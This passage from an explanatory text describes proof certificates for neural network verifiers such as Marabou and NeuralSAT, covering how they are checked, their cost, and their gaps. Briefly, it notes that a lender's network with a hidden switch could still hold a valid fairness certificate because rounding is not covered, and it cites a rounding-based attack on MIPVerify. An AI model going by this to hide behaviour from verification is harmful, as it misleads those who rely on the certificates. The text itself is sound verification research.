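| active: s ≥ 0 and h = s | s = x + 2p − 5, h = s, y = h − 1 | y − x − 2p + 6 = 0 | 0 − 7 − 0 + 6 = −1 |

All the multipliers are 1 here. In both cases the left side would have to equal zero but is always negative, so neither case has a solution.

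The checker goes through the certificate as follows:

1. It confirms that the top of the tree contains the same constraints as the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both the active and the inactive case.
3. If the verifier tightened a neuron's limits along the way, it confirms that the step follows one of a short list of permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, it adds up the equations and confirms the contradiction.

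A certificate doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. The lender's network with the hidden switch is fair in exact arithmetic, so it could have a valid certificate of fairness.

### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The certificates for these 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected only 77. An SMT solver then proved each of those 77 cases impossible in under 20 seconds, so all 113 verdicts were right even though some certificates contained errors. This suggests that the two kinds of tool can be combined efficiently, with a fast verifier handling most cases and a slower, more precise solver handling the few where rounding causes errors.

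Writing the certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 percent on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the query. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods, which certificates did not yet support, so the slowdown compared with Marabou at full speed was probably larger. The certificates also did not cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search begins, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

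Proof size is a more basic limitation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a certificate grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that the same result can have more than one proof, so a verifier may be able to avoid some of this growth by looking for a smaller one.

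The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an alternative written in Imandra, a language in which people can also prove programs correct. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

### Certificates from faster verifiers

Duong and colleagues extended NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write certificates in a common format. These certificates list only the cases, such as "neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive", without the numbers that prove each one impossible. This keeps the files compact, but the checker, which is about 800 lines of code, has to solve an optimisation problem for every case.

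The test of the new checker used 400 robustness problems for 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding, writing and checking the proof. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Part of the difference comes from the speed of the verifiers, since the time limit included the search for a proof.

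The new checker uses Gurobi to solve each case. Duong and colleagues assume that Gurobi is correct and suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. MIPVerify, which Jia and Rinard attacked, also uses Gurobi, so rounding errors in the optimiser could still affect a certificate that passes this check. Marabou's certificates take more work to produce, but checking them requires no optimiser.

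By 2026, versions of Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN could produce certificates. VNN-COMP did not require them, though Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a long-term goal.

Z3 can also produce proofs, so Fairify could in principle save one for every UNSAT cell. Each proof would be about a pruned network, so a checker would have to recompute the interval bounds that justify removing each neuron. The checker would also have to confirm that the cells cover the whole input space and that any two people whom the specification compares share a cell, because the individual proofs could all be valid even if the input space were divided incorrectly.
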